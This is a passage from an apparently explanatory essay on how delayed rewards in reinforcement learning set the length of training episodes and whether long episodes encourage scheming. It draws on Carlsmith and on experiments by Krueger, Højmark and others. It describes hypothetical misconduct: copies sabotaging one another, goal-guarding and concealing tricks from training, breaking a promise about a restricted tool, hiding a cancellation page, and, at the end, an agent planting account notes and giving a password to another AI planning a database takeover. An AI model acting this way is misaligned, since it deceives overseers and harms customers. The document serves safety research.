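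GRPO connects episodes differently because it compares several attempts at the same task. The attempts compete instead of sharing a reward, but the result of one still affects the update for another. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts succeeded and each success counted as +0.75. If one of them could make the other fail, the average would drop to 0.125 and its own credit would rise to +0.875. Redwood Research points out that training would select for such sabotage if an attempt ever found a way to do it. Developers normally run the attempts in separate copies of the environment, which removes the opportunity.

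Notes let an agent affect tasks that haven't started. Suppose the laboratory agent writes down what it tried each afternoon and reads the file before its next proposal. In ordinary training, the reward for that proposal reinforces or discourages only what the agent wrote while making it, so the agent isn't penalized if the previous day's note was useless. If the developers rely entirely on notes and don't update the weights, there is no incentivized episode, even if the file lasts for months.

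### Training that never stops

An episode can't extend past the end of the training run, because a consequence can't influence an update that has already happened. In Carlsmith's example of a run from 1 January to 1 July, the first actions have up to six months for their consequences to affect training, while an action on 1 June has at most a month. If the support agent's company used that schedule with 90-day renewals, conversations after 2 April would receive no reward before the run ended.

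The length of a training run limits how delayed a reward can be only when the model is trained on its own actions. A company can train a model for one week on replies that human staff wrote to customers five years ago and records of whether those customers are still subscribed. The updates then make a reply more or less likely because of its consequences over five years. In such cases, the limit is the time between the recorded action and the last update.

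If training continues indefinitely, there is no last update, so there is no fixed limit on when an episode ends. Carlsmith generally assumes this kind of training, in which a developer keeps sampling a deployed model's interactions, rewarding them and updating its weights. After two years of deployment, an update could in principle be based on something the model did two years earlier.

Even without a fixed limit, an episode ends when its reward is final. If that happens on day 90, the episode ends that day, even if training goes on for a decade. Likewise, Cursor's training on reactions that arrive within hours could continue for months without any episode lasting that long. Record-keeping also limits an episode's length, because if the company deletes transcripts after a year, it can't use later news to adjust the replies in them.

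Some episodes have no sharp end. An agent that looks after a customer's account for years might receive a reward every day, with later rewards discounted by 1% a day. The reward a year after an action then carries about 2.6% of its full weight. That reward is still inside the episode by the causal test, but the influence of rewards on how the action is trained shrinks with delay until it is lost in the noise.

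### When today's choice sets tomorrow's reward

Carlsmith describes an agent that chooses once a day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developer calls each day an episode and rewards each day's action only with that day's reward. After consulting several researchers, Carlsmith concluded, with some hesitation, that some algorithms would not teach the agent to give, even though it would earn far more over a month by giving.

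We can see why by working through a simple policy gradient. Suppose the agent chooses afresh each day whether to cooperate (give) or defect (take), with equal probability. The policy gradient multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of today's action with respect to the agent's preference for cooperating, which is +0.5 if it cooperated and −0.5 if it defected.

| Yesterday | Today | Today's reward | Push towards cooperating |
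|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 10 | +5 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 11 | −5.5 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Defected | Defects | 1 | −0.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average push is −0.25, towards defecting. Yesterday's gift of 10 reinforces both of today's choices equally, so it has no effect on average.

Carlsmith remained uneasy about this because a day that begins with a gift brings much more reward than expected, and he wondered whether training might strengthen the policies that tend to reach such days. That doesn't happen in the calculation above, because today's choice is independent of yesterday's. But if the two choices match with probability m, the average reward is 10m on days when the agent cooperates and 11 − 10m on days when it defects. Cooperating then appears better whenever m is above 55%, and an algorithm that credits an action with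 the average reward that accompanies it can learn to cooperate without taking the next day's reward into account.

Notes could create such a match. An agent that tends to write careful notes will usually find careful notes when it starts work, and its good results may then reinforce everything it does that day, including its note-taking. Comparing several attempts that start from the same file would remove this effect, because good notes would also raise the average.

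### Krueger's experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a similar dilemma on simple agents. Their concern was that a system that recommends news can become more accurate either by predicting its readers better or by changing who its readers are and what they like. They wanted to know which algorithms would take the second route when the developer intended only the first. In their version of the dilemma, the agent's reward depends on its current and previous actions:

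| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating earns half a point less than defecting now but adds one point to the reward at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so that each action received credit only for its immediate reward. They intended the agent to be short-sighted, so they counted cooperation as a failure.

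| Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method | Almost always defected |
| Population-based training around REINFORCE | Often cooperated, with a large population and frequent selection |
| A second REINFORCE loop around the first | Cooperated only when the outer loop added up rewards over more than one step |
| Q-learning from a specially chosen start | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs |
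| Q-learning without such a start | Always defected |

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. These experiments used populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 learners and ranked learners by their reward at the last step of the interval. Larger populations are more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and with shorter intervals there are more chances to copy it.

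One of the two explanations Krueger and colleagues propose is that selection covers a longer period than a single update, so a learner can benefit from its own earlier cooperation by the time selection takes place. The experiment with a second REINFORCE loop supports this, because cooperation disappeared when the outer loop covered only one step.

But population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even when selection happened at every step. The other explanation is that a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, and therefore tends to have a high reward. In the paper's example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns ½, so the method replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns ½, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −½. From then on both defectors earn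 −½, less than the three cooperators, so defection doesn't take over.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Here the agent took the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and chose at random the other 10%. When the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns ½ and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent switches to defecting, but after the first step this usually earns −½. The estimate soon falls and the agent returns to cooperating. In the runs that failed the test, the two estimates stayed close, at about −0.07, and the agent cooperated roughly 80–90% of the time. The pattern persisted when the runs lasted 50,000 steps instead of 3,000.

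The Q-learning result depended on an artificial start. The researchers gave each agent one invented memory of defecting and earning −½, and began the game as if the agent had just cooperated. The result therefore shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee a one-step episode, but it isn't evidence that failures are common.

They also tested a remedy they call context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step so that a different learner benefits from each act of cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the level of plain REINFORCE in most settings, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time.

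A more realistic experiment simulated a news service. Showing a reader an article increased her interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. Population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection for accuracy every ten steps, improved accuracy faster but also changed the readership and its interests faster. The effect appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, and context swapping didn't reduce it. The researchers built articles' influence on readers into the simulation, so the results are evidence of how much selection amplifies such an influence, not of how large it is in reality.

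### Choosing checkpoints by long-run retention

Population-based training is an example of an outer loop, a selection step above ordinary training. A company could create an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose it trains the support agent on same-day ratings, saves eight versions along the way, gives each to a separate group of customers, and keeps the one with the best retention after 90 days. The gradients depend only on same-day ratings, but the choice between versions depends on 90-day retention. The version the company keeps may therefore have habits that were selected because they kept customers for three months.

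Carlsmith thinks such loops often exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Choosing one of eight versions halves the field three times, so a company that waits 90 days for each comparison can make four comparisons a year, or 12 halvings. Carlsmith suggests elsewhere that each of 100 extra gradient updates might halve the set of goals a model could still have. With one update every five hours, a model would get about 1,750 updates a year.

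The comparison between versions is also noisy, since detecting a half-percentage-point difference in retention takes about 102,000 customers per version. And the company can choose only among versions that training has already produced. If training on same-day ratings has led all eight to make false promises, the company can select the one that makes the fewest, but it can't create an honest one by selection.

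However, an outer loop can matter more when the gradients favour neither of two behaviours. If two ways of closing a conversation earn the same rating but one leads to better retention, even weak selection can decide between them. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selection often produced cooperation even though every gradient update favoured defection. But selection in those experiments was frequent, the populations were large, and the winners' parameters went straight back into training. A 90-day wait for the reward rules out frequent selection.

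A company should also be careful about measuring retention only among customers who are still there after the first month, because a version can then score well by driving away difficult customers early. The simulated news service became more accurate in a similar way, by changing its readership.

Carlsmith also mentions looser kinds of selection. Researchers try many training methods and keep those that work, and models whose tendencies spread more effectively may become more common over time. He considers these pressures weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely scheming is.

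### Language agents rewarded across several attempts

Some developers deliberately let gradients cross the boundary between episodes. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced a method called LaMer in which an agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position with its earlier attempts and reflections in context. Each attempt is an episode in the intuitive sense, but the return for an action in attempt n also includes the later attempts:

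Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σₘ₍>ₙ₎ γₜᵣₐⱼᵐ⁻ⁿ g₀⁽ᵐ⁾

Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return from the rest of the current attempt, g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the whole return of a later attempt m, and γₜᵣₐⱼ is a discount per attempt, usually 0.6. An action in the first attempt gets 60% of the credit for success in the second and 36% for success in the third. The next attempt's reward also trains the reflection written before it, so a useful note earns credit for improving that attempt. The laboratory agent's notes get no such credit in ordinary training.

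The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), MineSweeper and a simulated web shop. They compared their method with standard training that used the same number of attempts per update but rewarded each attempt separately. The figures below show the percentage of tasks solved with their method and with the strongest standard method.

| Task | First attempt, standard | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, standard | Within three attempts, LaMer |
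|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Web shop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On two of the three tasks, the LaMer agent did worse than the standard agent at first and much better by the end, as one would expect if it had learned to use the first attempt to gather information, even when that made immediate success less likely. It also trained on fewer first attempts than the standard agent, which may explain part of the early deficit. Either way, a developer who looked only at single attempts would have misjudged what the training rewarded.

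The discount adjusts the strength of this pressure. A discount of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and the web shop, while 0.9 helped in MineSweeper. At 0.9, the first attempt's return includes 81% of the third attempt's reward.

*MAGE* (2026) uses a similar return but rewards each attempt for its improvement, which is its score minus the previous attempt's score. Scores of 0.2 and then 0.9 earn rewards of 0.2 and 0.7, and scores of 0.6 and then 0.9 earn 0.6 and 0.3. Without a discount, the rewards in both cases add up to 0.9, the score of the last attempt, so a poor first attempt doesn't lower the total. With a discount, earlier improvement counts for more.

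Carlsmith gives an example of the same kind of pressure in ordinary language model training. Developers train a model to predict the next token, but its computation at one position can also help it predict later tokens, and training rewards that too. Someone who treated each token as an episode would wrongly conclude that training never encourages a model to prepare for later tokens.

LaMer's three attempts at a puzzle are close together in time, so its longer episodes needn't involve long delays. But the formula doesn't depend on how long an attempt takes. If each attempt were a month of looking after a customer, the same discount of 0.6 would give an action in the first month 36% of the credit for the third month's result.

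## Whether longer training horizons produce goals that outlast the episode

### The same argument at every length

If the support agent's company waits 90 days before assigning each reward, training pushes the agent to take into account what happens on day 60. It is a separate question whether training also makes the agent more likely to pursue outcomes on day 91 or over the next ten years.

Carlsmith's main argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training puts no direct pressure on a model to have them, because no update depends on anything that happens after the episode. Training also penalises such a goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the episode. He imagines a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. A model that cares only that someone eventually solves the problem might spend the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to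 work on it over the next century. The letter earns no reward, so training would make the model less likely to write one.

Carlsmith thinks this argument is equally strong for five-minute and year-long episodes. A month-long episode teaches a model to account for a month of consequences, but that is far short of a trillion years, and no training process can directly punish a model for ignoring distant galaxies in the year five trillion.

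The basic argument that goals will outlast the episode doesn't depend on episode length either. It is that goals may not have time limits by default. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for the mathematics model to learn, and it doesn't include a five-minute limit. Carlsmith compares this to people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or out of their control. If the argument is right, even five-minute episodes could produce a goal with no time limit, and finding such a goal in a model wouldn't show that long episodes had caused it.

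Delayed rewards therefore matter here only if longer episodes change the odds that a model learns goals that outlast the episode. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes raise those odds at least somewhat, though he acknowledges that he can offer little support for this.

### Practice in thinking ahead

Carlsmith's most concrete reason is that a model pursuing a distant goal may also need suitable heuristics, habits of attention and beliefs about how events unfold. Training on long episodes would already have built many of these, so a long-term goal would require less additional change. This reasoning would not apply if a model were a general-purpose planner whose goal was separate and could be swapped for another with immediate effect. Long episodes would then improve the planner without affecting the goal. Carlsmith doubts that people work this way and suspects that AI models may not either. More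 speculatively, he suggests that a model trained on long episodes might simply think more about what happens after the episode, which would give it more later outcomes that its goals could come to concern.

How much practice a model gets at planning ahead depends on the task as well as the delay. The support agent sends six replies in three minutes. To raise retention, it may only have to learn that certain kinds of answer precede renewals, and it can learn this without reasoning about the next three months. The agent that writes to a customer every week for 90 days has to plan, see how the plan turns out and adjust it. Both have a 90-day episode, but the argument from practice is much stronger for the second agent. The argument is somewhat weaker for language models in general because they start out trained on human writing, which is full of long-range plans, so longer episodes may add less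 than one would expect.

A little evidence suggests that habits from long training carry over to tasks that don't need them. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained at several horizons. On one easy task, the agent trained at a shorter setting (8K) succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 turns on average, while the agent trained at the longest setting (16K) succeeded in three and took 23. On another easy task, the 16K agent often produced a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then broke the script or got stuck correcting it. The same persistence helped on tasks where an agent has to recover from mistakes. Eight attempts are very few, and a habit of carrying on isn't a goal about the distant future, but Carlsmith's argument depends on this kind of spillover.

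Longer episodes might also encourage situational awareness, or goal-directed behaviour in general, because both are useful for long tasks. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside because he is discussing only models that already have both, but it would still be relevant to estimating how likely long-episode training is to produce a schemer.

### From a year to indefinitely

Carlsmith also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model training has pushed to care about the next year is more likely to go on to optimize over the indefinite future than one pushed to care about the next five minutes. He says he doesn't know how to justify this.

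Simplicity might favour goals with no time limit over goals with one, because "for ever" requires no number. But it doesn't explain why a long limit would give way more easily than a short one. After discussing the simplicity argument with Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, Carlsmith notes that "five minutes" doesn't seem meaningfully simpler than "a month".

A better defence may be that long episodes contain proportionally fewer conflicts between the limited goal and the unlimited one. This argument extends Carlsmith's gold-coin example, but he does not make it himself. Suppose an agent can spend an hour either picking up ten coins by hand or digging a mine that yields one coin an hour from then on. An agent that wants coins over all time always digs, while one that cares only about the current episode digs if the mine will yield more than ten coins before the episode ends.

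| | 10-hour episode | 30-day episode |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in which the two agents act differently | All 10 | The last 10 of 720 |
| Coins for the agent with the limited goal | 100 | 258,895 |
| Coins for the agent with the unlimited goal | 45 | 258,840 |
| Share of the reward lost to the unlimited goal | 55% | 0.02% |

An agent with the unlimited goal collects 55 fewer coins in both cases. Training would easily detect a loss of 55 coins out of 100, but a loss of 55 out of nearly 259,000 would probably be hidden by normal variation between runs. So a long episode could make an unlimited goal more likely to persist without ever rewarding it.

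The support agent is in a similar position, because most effects of a conversation about a bill will occur within 90 days. An agent that wants the customer to stay forever will therefore rarely earn less reward than one that wants her to stay until day 90. But when the two goals earn equal reward, other influences, such as what the model learned before reinforcement learning, determine which one it learns. A developer can also add tasks in which the two goals conflict more often.

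### Calendar time and the model's own clock

A model may measure its tasks in tokens, simulated steps or clicks, while the incentivized episode is a period of calendar time. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely. A goal about consequences stays within the episode only if it excludes consequences after some calendar time, and a model may have no clear sense of calendar time when its goals first form.

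A late reward makes the mismatch worse. In a ten-minute game, the model is still playing when the game ends, so it can learn what the end looks like. The support agent finishes writing after three minutes, so nothing it observes distinguishes day 89 from day 91. It could learn about the cut-off only indirectly, for example by working out how the company calculates its rewards.

However, a goal can stay within the episode without referring to time. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer leads to. Similarly, a support agent could learn to want billing errors corrected and have no further interest in a customer once the bill is right. The mismatch between clocks matters only if the model cares about open-ended consequences.

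Delays that vary from case to case might make an unlimited goal even more likely, because they make it harder to learn a fixed number of days, but a model could still learn a limited goal. This is an inference from the argument about clocks, without experimental support. Suppose some of the laboratory's experiments take two days and others eight months. No single cut-off fits them all, but the goal that an experiment should eventually work does. A goal that ends when the result comes in also fits every case, and if the laboratory tells the agent when each result is due, the agent could learn to care only until that date.

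### Penalties too weak to notice

The case against beyond-episode goals assumes that training detects the reward a model loses by pursuing them. When a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, a model that spends its five minutes on a letter instead fails immediately. But suppose a support agent whose goal has no time limit uses a little of each conversation for something that will advance the goal next year, and this lowers 90-day renewals by a tenth of a percentage point. By the sample-size rule used earlier, detecting the loss would take about 2.6 million customers in each group, so training would discourage the goal only very weakly.

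This weakness also limits the argument that delay has an effect. If a signal is too noisy to remove a far-reaching goal, it is probably too noisy to have created one. The goal would have to come from somewhere else, such as the original training on human text or other reinforcement learning with quick, clear rewards. The delayed reward would only have failed to remove it.

Developers can make the penalty stronger. Carlsmith suggests offering the model a chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and training it not to accept. A developer who does this with a support agent doesn't have to wait 90 days, because they can penalise the choice as soon as the agent makes it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method as long as the model lacks situational awareness. A model that understands its training might turn the offer down to keep its long-term goal, and the goal would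 then remain.

In most stories about scheming, the model first acquires a long-term goal and later concludes that playing along in training will serve that goal. Carlsmith also considers whether training could create the goal because scheming earns high reward. A model with a mediocre short-term goal, such as satisfying its curiosity during the episode, might score better if it cared about the far future and therefore played along. But gradient descent changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. Making the curiosity slightly more far-sighted might not improve it, because the developers would still be able to modify the model throughout the slightly longer period. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to his synapses would make him devote himself to humanity's long-term future. Carlsmith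 doesn't rule the process out, since people have also wrongly believed that eyes couldn't evolve in small steps.

Episode length could matter more for this process than for the others, though this too is an inference. A model whose goals already cover the next year may need only a slightly longer horizon to reach a time when it predicts it will no longer be trained, while a model whose goals cover the next five minutes would need a far larger change.

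### Short episodes judged on long-run prospects

A company that wants an agent to maximize next year's profit can train it without waiting a year for each reward. Carlsmith describes how people could judge whether the agent's short-term behaviour is leading to that profit and reward it accordingly. If this works, the agent comes to care about next year's profit itself, so the company has deliberately created a goal that extends beyond the episode.

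This reverses the usual concern about delay. Rewarding a forecast keeps the episode shorter than waiting for the real result would, but it may give the agent a goal that extends well beyond the episode. The table shows what the company would get if each kind of reward worked exactly as the company hoped.

| Reward for the support agent | Incentivized episode | What the agent would care about | Beyond-episode goal? |
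|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal on day 90 | 90 days | Keeping the customer until day 90 | No |
| Log-in on day 7, as a stand-in for renewal | 7 days | Keeping the customer until day 90 | Yes |
| A grader's estimate, the same afternoon, of whether she will stay three years | A few hours | Keeping the customer for three years | Yes |

The agent could learn to care about log-ins or the grader's approval, which occur within the episode, instead of the long-term goal the company wants. Carlsmith points out that training must avoid producing this kind of reward-seeker if it is to instill the long-term goal. He also notes that if the graders are good enough and hard to manipulate, an agent that sincerely wants long-term profit has little to gain from gaming their assessments. Similarly, an employee with a perceptive manager may get the best reviews by working for the company's success without thinking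 about the manager.

He nonetheless thinks such agents are at risk of scheming. The training directs their thinking towards the distant future. The graders, rather than the length of the episode, now limit how far ahead the agents think, and the graders may have three years in mind, or no particular date.

Carlsmith also worries that rewards based on people's judgements distinguish less well between the long-term goals a model might be learning than rewards based on real outcomes. People may judge that an agent's plan is likely to make a company successful in three years, but be unable to tell whether it will also do a great deal of harm to others. Rewards based on the actual consequences three years later could take that harm into account. With rewards based on judgements, an agent indifferent to the harm might get the same reward as one that wants to avoid it, which increases the chance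 of accidentally producing a goal that leads to scheming.

This comparison favours real outcomes only if someone measures the right ones. Suppose a support agent keeps customers by making it hard to find the cancellation page. On day 90, the billing database records these customers as renewals, so the agent gets rewarded. A grader who read the transcripts would probably object. A late reward based on a single number can therefore distinguish goals less well than a careful early judgement, even though it doesn't rest on a forecast.

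Developers already reward some behaviour for its expected long-term effects. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who uses short conversations to train a chatbot to be harmless, but wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Developers also don't want a model to complete a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century later. He concludes that long episodes, and short episodes aimed at long-term results, both make the goals that motivate scheming more likely, and that companies will have strong incentives to use both kinds of training. He expects such training to become harder as the results become more distant, which may push developers towards agents assembled from trained models, where no gradient depends directly on whether the whole system reaches its long-term goal.

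### Ngo and Christiano on 100 and 10,000 days

In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Risks from Narrow, Non-Agentic AI*, AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated how models might extend what they learn on short tasks. They were discussing Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, which describes two ways AI development could go wrong. According to *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, the two differ in how the models' objectives generalise. In one, models learn an easily measured objective, such as high scores, that isn't what people want. In the other, they learn to seek influence and behave well only until they no longer need to.

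Ngo argued that trial and error is very difficult on real-world tasks with delayed results, and that developers will more likely teach models to reason well on quick tasks and then use them on slow ones. He saw little reason why a model that understood the world in detail would strongly favour easily measured goals on the slow tasks. People given verbal instructions in an unfamiliar field can quickly grasp and pursue sophisticated concepts, so perhaps models could too.

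Christiano replied that there are many plausible ways for a model to extend its reasoning from 100 days to 10,000. It could spend today acquiring money and other flexible forms of influence, then tomorrow follow a policy for the remaining 9,999 days. It could apply a short-term predictor over more steps. It could deduce which actions are good over the longer period. Or, having learned to group seconds into minutes and days into weeks, it could group months into years. If a developer trains a model over longer and longer horizons, from three seconds to 30 seconds to five minutes, ways of reasoning that fail at longer horizons will gradually disappear, leaving those that still work.

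He feared that trained models would therefore be able to plan further ahead than their training had required, and that many would pursue long-term goals closely related to their short-term ones. A support agent trained on 90-day renewals might try to maximise renewals over decades. The two men disagreed about how closely long-term goals match their short-term versions. Ngo observed that organisations that optimise for short-term customer retention lose long-term retention. Christiano answered that goals such as earning money or surviving are continuous with their short-term versions, and that firms exploit this.

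Christiano called these questions "pretty wide open". He thought it completely unclear whether a model that extends its reasoning to longer periods will also extend its goals from what developers can measure to what they can't. Ngo came to see both kinds of bad generalisation as plausible, but doubted that the kind involving easily measured goals would lead to catastrophe, because people could keep replacing the models with better ones.

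Christiano's list is a stronger argument that models can learn to plan far ahead than that they will care about the distant future. A model that can plan for 10,000 days might do so only when a user asks it to. The exception is his example of acquiring money and influence, which are useful for almost any later purpose. A model that learns to gather them for a 100-day task already behaves much as it would if it had a longer goal, so training on that task would do little to distinguish a 100-day goal from a longer one.

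### Experiments with longer tasks

Experiments have tested parts of this argument about planning. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach nearby destinations and tested them on distant ones. Their theory relies on a property called planning invariance, which an agent has if it chooses the same action whether it is aiming for a distant goal g or a waypoint w on the way there:

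π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Suppose an agent with planning invariance can reach any goal within ten metres of wherever it starts. If its goal is 20 metres away, it acts as if it were heading for a point halfway, which it knows how to reach, and from there it can reach the goal. It can reach goals 40 metres away in the same way, then 80, and so on. Myers and colleagues prove this for agents that choose actions using a learned estimate of distance, if the estimate obeys the triangle inequality (going through a waypoint is never shorter than going directly). They also show that an agent without planning invariance can act perfectly up to some distance and fail one step beyond it.

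Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measure this with η (eta), the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps after each doubling. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for some methods and about 0.8 for one designed around the triangle inequality. Going from a distance of 100 to 10,000 takes between six and seven doublings. If η stayed constant, an agent that always succeeded at 100 would succeed about 23% of the time at 10,000 with an η of 0.8, and about 1% of the time with an η of 0.5. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most ten metres away. Some methods carried over to greater distances better than others, but none did so perfectly.

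Results for language models are mixed. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim and colleagues (2026) built tasks that required the same reasoning but different numbers of actions. The tasks included Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour, and web navigation. Length alone could make training severely unstable. Agents did better when they could combine several steps into one action or work towards subgoals, and this training also improved their performance on longer versions they hadn't practised.

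*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports much worse generalisation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to complete four-action tasks perfectly by imitating correct examples, but it completed only 25% of eight-action tasks and none of the 16-action ones. Accumulated mistakes don't fully explain the failures. Even when the researchers supplied a correct record of everything so far, the model chose the right action only 69% of the time after the fourth stage of the eight-action tasks, and 50% of the time on the 16-action tasks. The model was small and learned by imitation, so the result is weak evidence about a leading model after extensive reinforcement learning, but it does show that success on short tasks doesn't automatically extend to longer ones.

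In all these experiments, the researchers supply the goal and measure whether the agent can reach it. The robot that walks 20 metres after training on 10 hasn't come to want more distant places, because the researchers told it where to go. The tasks vary the number of actions or the distance, but none involves rewards that arrive months later. The experiments are evidence about whether a model could pursue a distant goal if it had one.

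No published experiment appears to vary the length of training episodes and then measure how far into the future the model's own goals extend. Such an experiment would have to hold the number of decisions constant while changing how late their consequences arrive. It would then have to let the trained models choose between earlier and later benefits, including some beyond the length of the longest episode, without telling them which to prefer. Tests of scheming that supply a long-term goal can show what a model does with it, but not whether training would have given the model such a goal. *SchemeArena* (2026), for example, builds scenarios in which the prompts state a long-term goal outright or imply one through instructions and incentives.

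### Evidence that training produces reward-seeking

The best recent measurements of how reinforcement learning affects a model's motives concern reward rather than time horizons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines several checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed the grader would reward. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so observing the model is not normally enough to tell which it is doing.

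They therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents, written like textbooks and news articles, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, defines the "grader gap" as the difference between how often the two copies show a behaviour:

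gap = rate when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it − rate when these are reversed

In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that the task required it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. In tests of harmless matters such as coding style, the models' tendency to side with the grader also grew on average during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed less.

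The researchers taught the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test. They also checked the method on models whose motives they had shaped. Models trained to please a particular authority showed the largest gaps in favour of that authority. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 33 points on one coding-style measure, while a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests had a gap of 86 points.

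This is good evidence that more reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what the grader rewards. It doesn't show that longer episodes do so, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in a single run. Their method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something later, and only the second could be a schemer.

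Researchers might be able to separate them by extending the method. They could teach one copy of a model that graders' decisions affect what it can achieve after training, and teach another copy that these decisions have no such effect. If a model sought approval only when it believed that approval would matter later, it would be pursuing some further goal.

### Reward on one episode or on many

If training produces reward-seekers, it matters which rewards they seek. A 2026 forum essay compares models that want reward only on the current episode with models that want it for a wider "self", such as every copy that runs on the same weights. It calls a model goal-guarding if the model gives up some of this wider reward for now so that training won't change its goal. The essay also gives tentative probabilities for three types of reward-seeker in near-future deployments.

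| Type of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Wants reward on the current episode only | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and guards this goal | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode but doesn't guard this goal | 20% |

These figures apply only if the model is a reward-seeker of one of the three types. They are not probabilities that a model will scheme, and they rest on arguments rather than measurements.

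A wider goal is plausible partly because of what models learn before reinforcement learning. Human writing refers to an AI model by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual, and developers train models to have a consistent character. A model that starts to seek reward may therefore count other copies' rewards as its own. If episodes never affect one another, this mistake does not reduce the model's reward, so training creates no pressure to correct it. Models that guard their goals may also do better in safety evaluations, because deployment serves those goals and they will try to hide anything that would prevent it.

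The 55% for narrower reward-seekers rests mostly on cases where episodes interact. A developer might train a model to report its own misconduct in a separate episode after the main task. A model that cares about both episodes may conceal a trick to keep using it, and lose reward for the false report. Similarly, copies of a model that work on the same program may each be rewarded for their own part, so one that stops to help another loses reward. Training would then favour models that care only about the current episode. This may take only a small change, because the model already wants reward and just has to adopt a narrower idea of whose reward counts. The essay also expects near-future models to be poor at goal-guarding. It mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about the end of a conversation, as a sign that a model's idea of itself can be narrow.

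None of these reasons depends directly on how long an episode lasts. But long delays make episodes overlap, and a further inference is that this could work against beyond-episode goals. At any time, about 900,000 of the support agent's conversations are awaiting a reward. They share queues, billing staff and sometimes customers, so one can affect another in many ways. An agent that sacrificed one customer's renewal to help with several others would lose reward for that conversation, so training would discourage the sacrifice. The effect might be slight, because each such loss would be hard to detect.

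## What long episodes change for safety and how they could be kept short

A model can be dangerous even if its goal doesn't outlast its episode, because it may try to take control of its reward before the episode ends. Carlsmith imagines a world in which no AI system could seize the reward process, or take power from people more generally, for at least six months. A reward-seeker with a shorter episode gains nothing by helping other systems prepare a takeover, since its reward will be final before the takeover happens. It has reason to expose the plan if people would reward it for doing so, whereas a schemer may work towards the takeover from the beginning.

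A reward-seeker with a month-long episode has reason to support any attempt to seize control of its reward that would increase that reward within the month. Carlsmith therefore finds the limited time horizon of reward-seekers less reassuring when their episodes are longer.

### Five minutes and 90 days

Suppose two companies run the same support agent, which sends six replies in three minutes and whose only goal is reward on the episode. At the first company, a program scores the transcript, and the reward is final within five minutes. At the second, the reward depends on whether the customer still subscribes on day 90.

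The five-minute agent can cheat only through the transcript or the scoring program, for example by writing phrases that the program scores too highly. The 90-day agent can also gain from anything that changes the customer's record during the next three months. It might add a note to her account telling staff to ignore any request to cancel, or give a password to another AI system that plans to take over the company's database in week ten.

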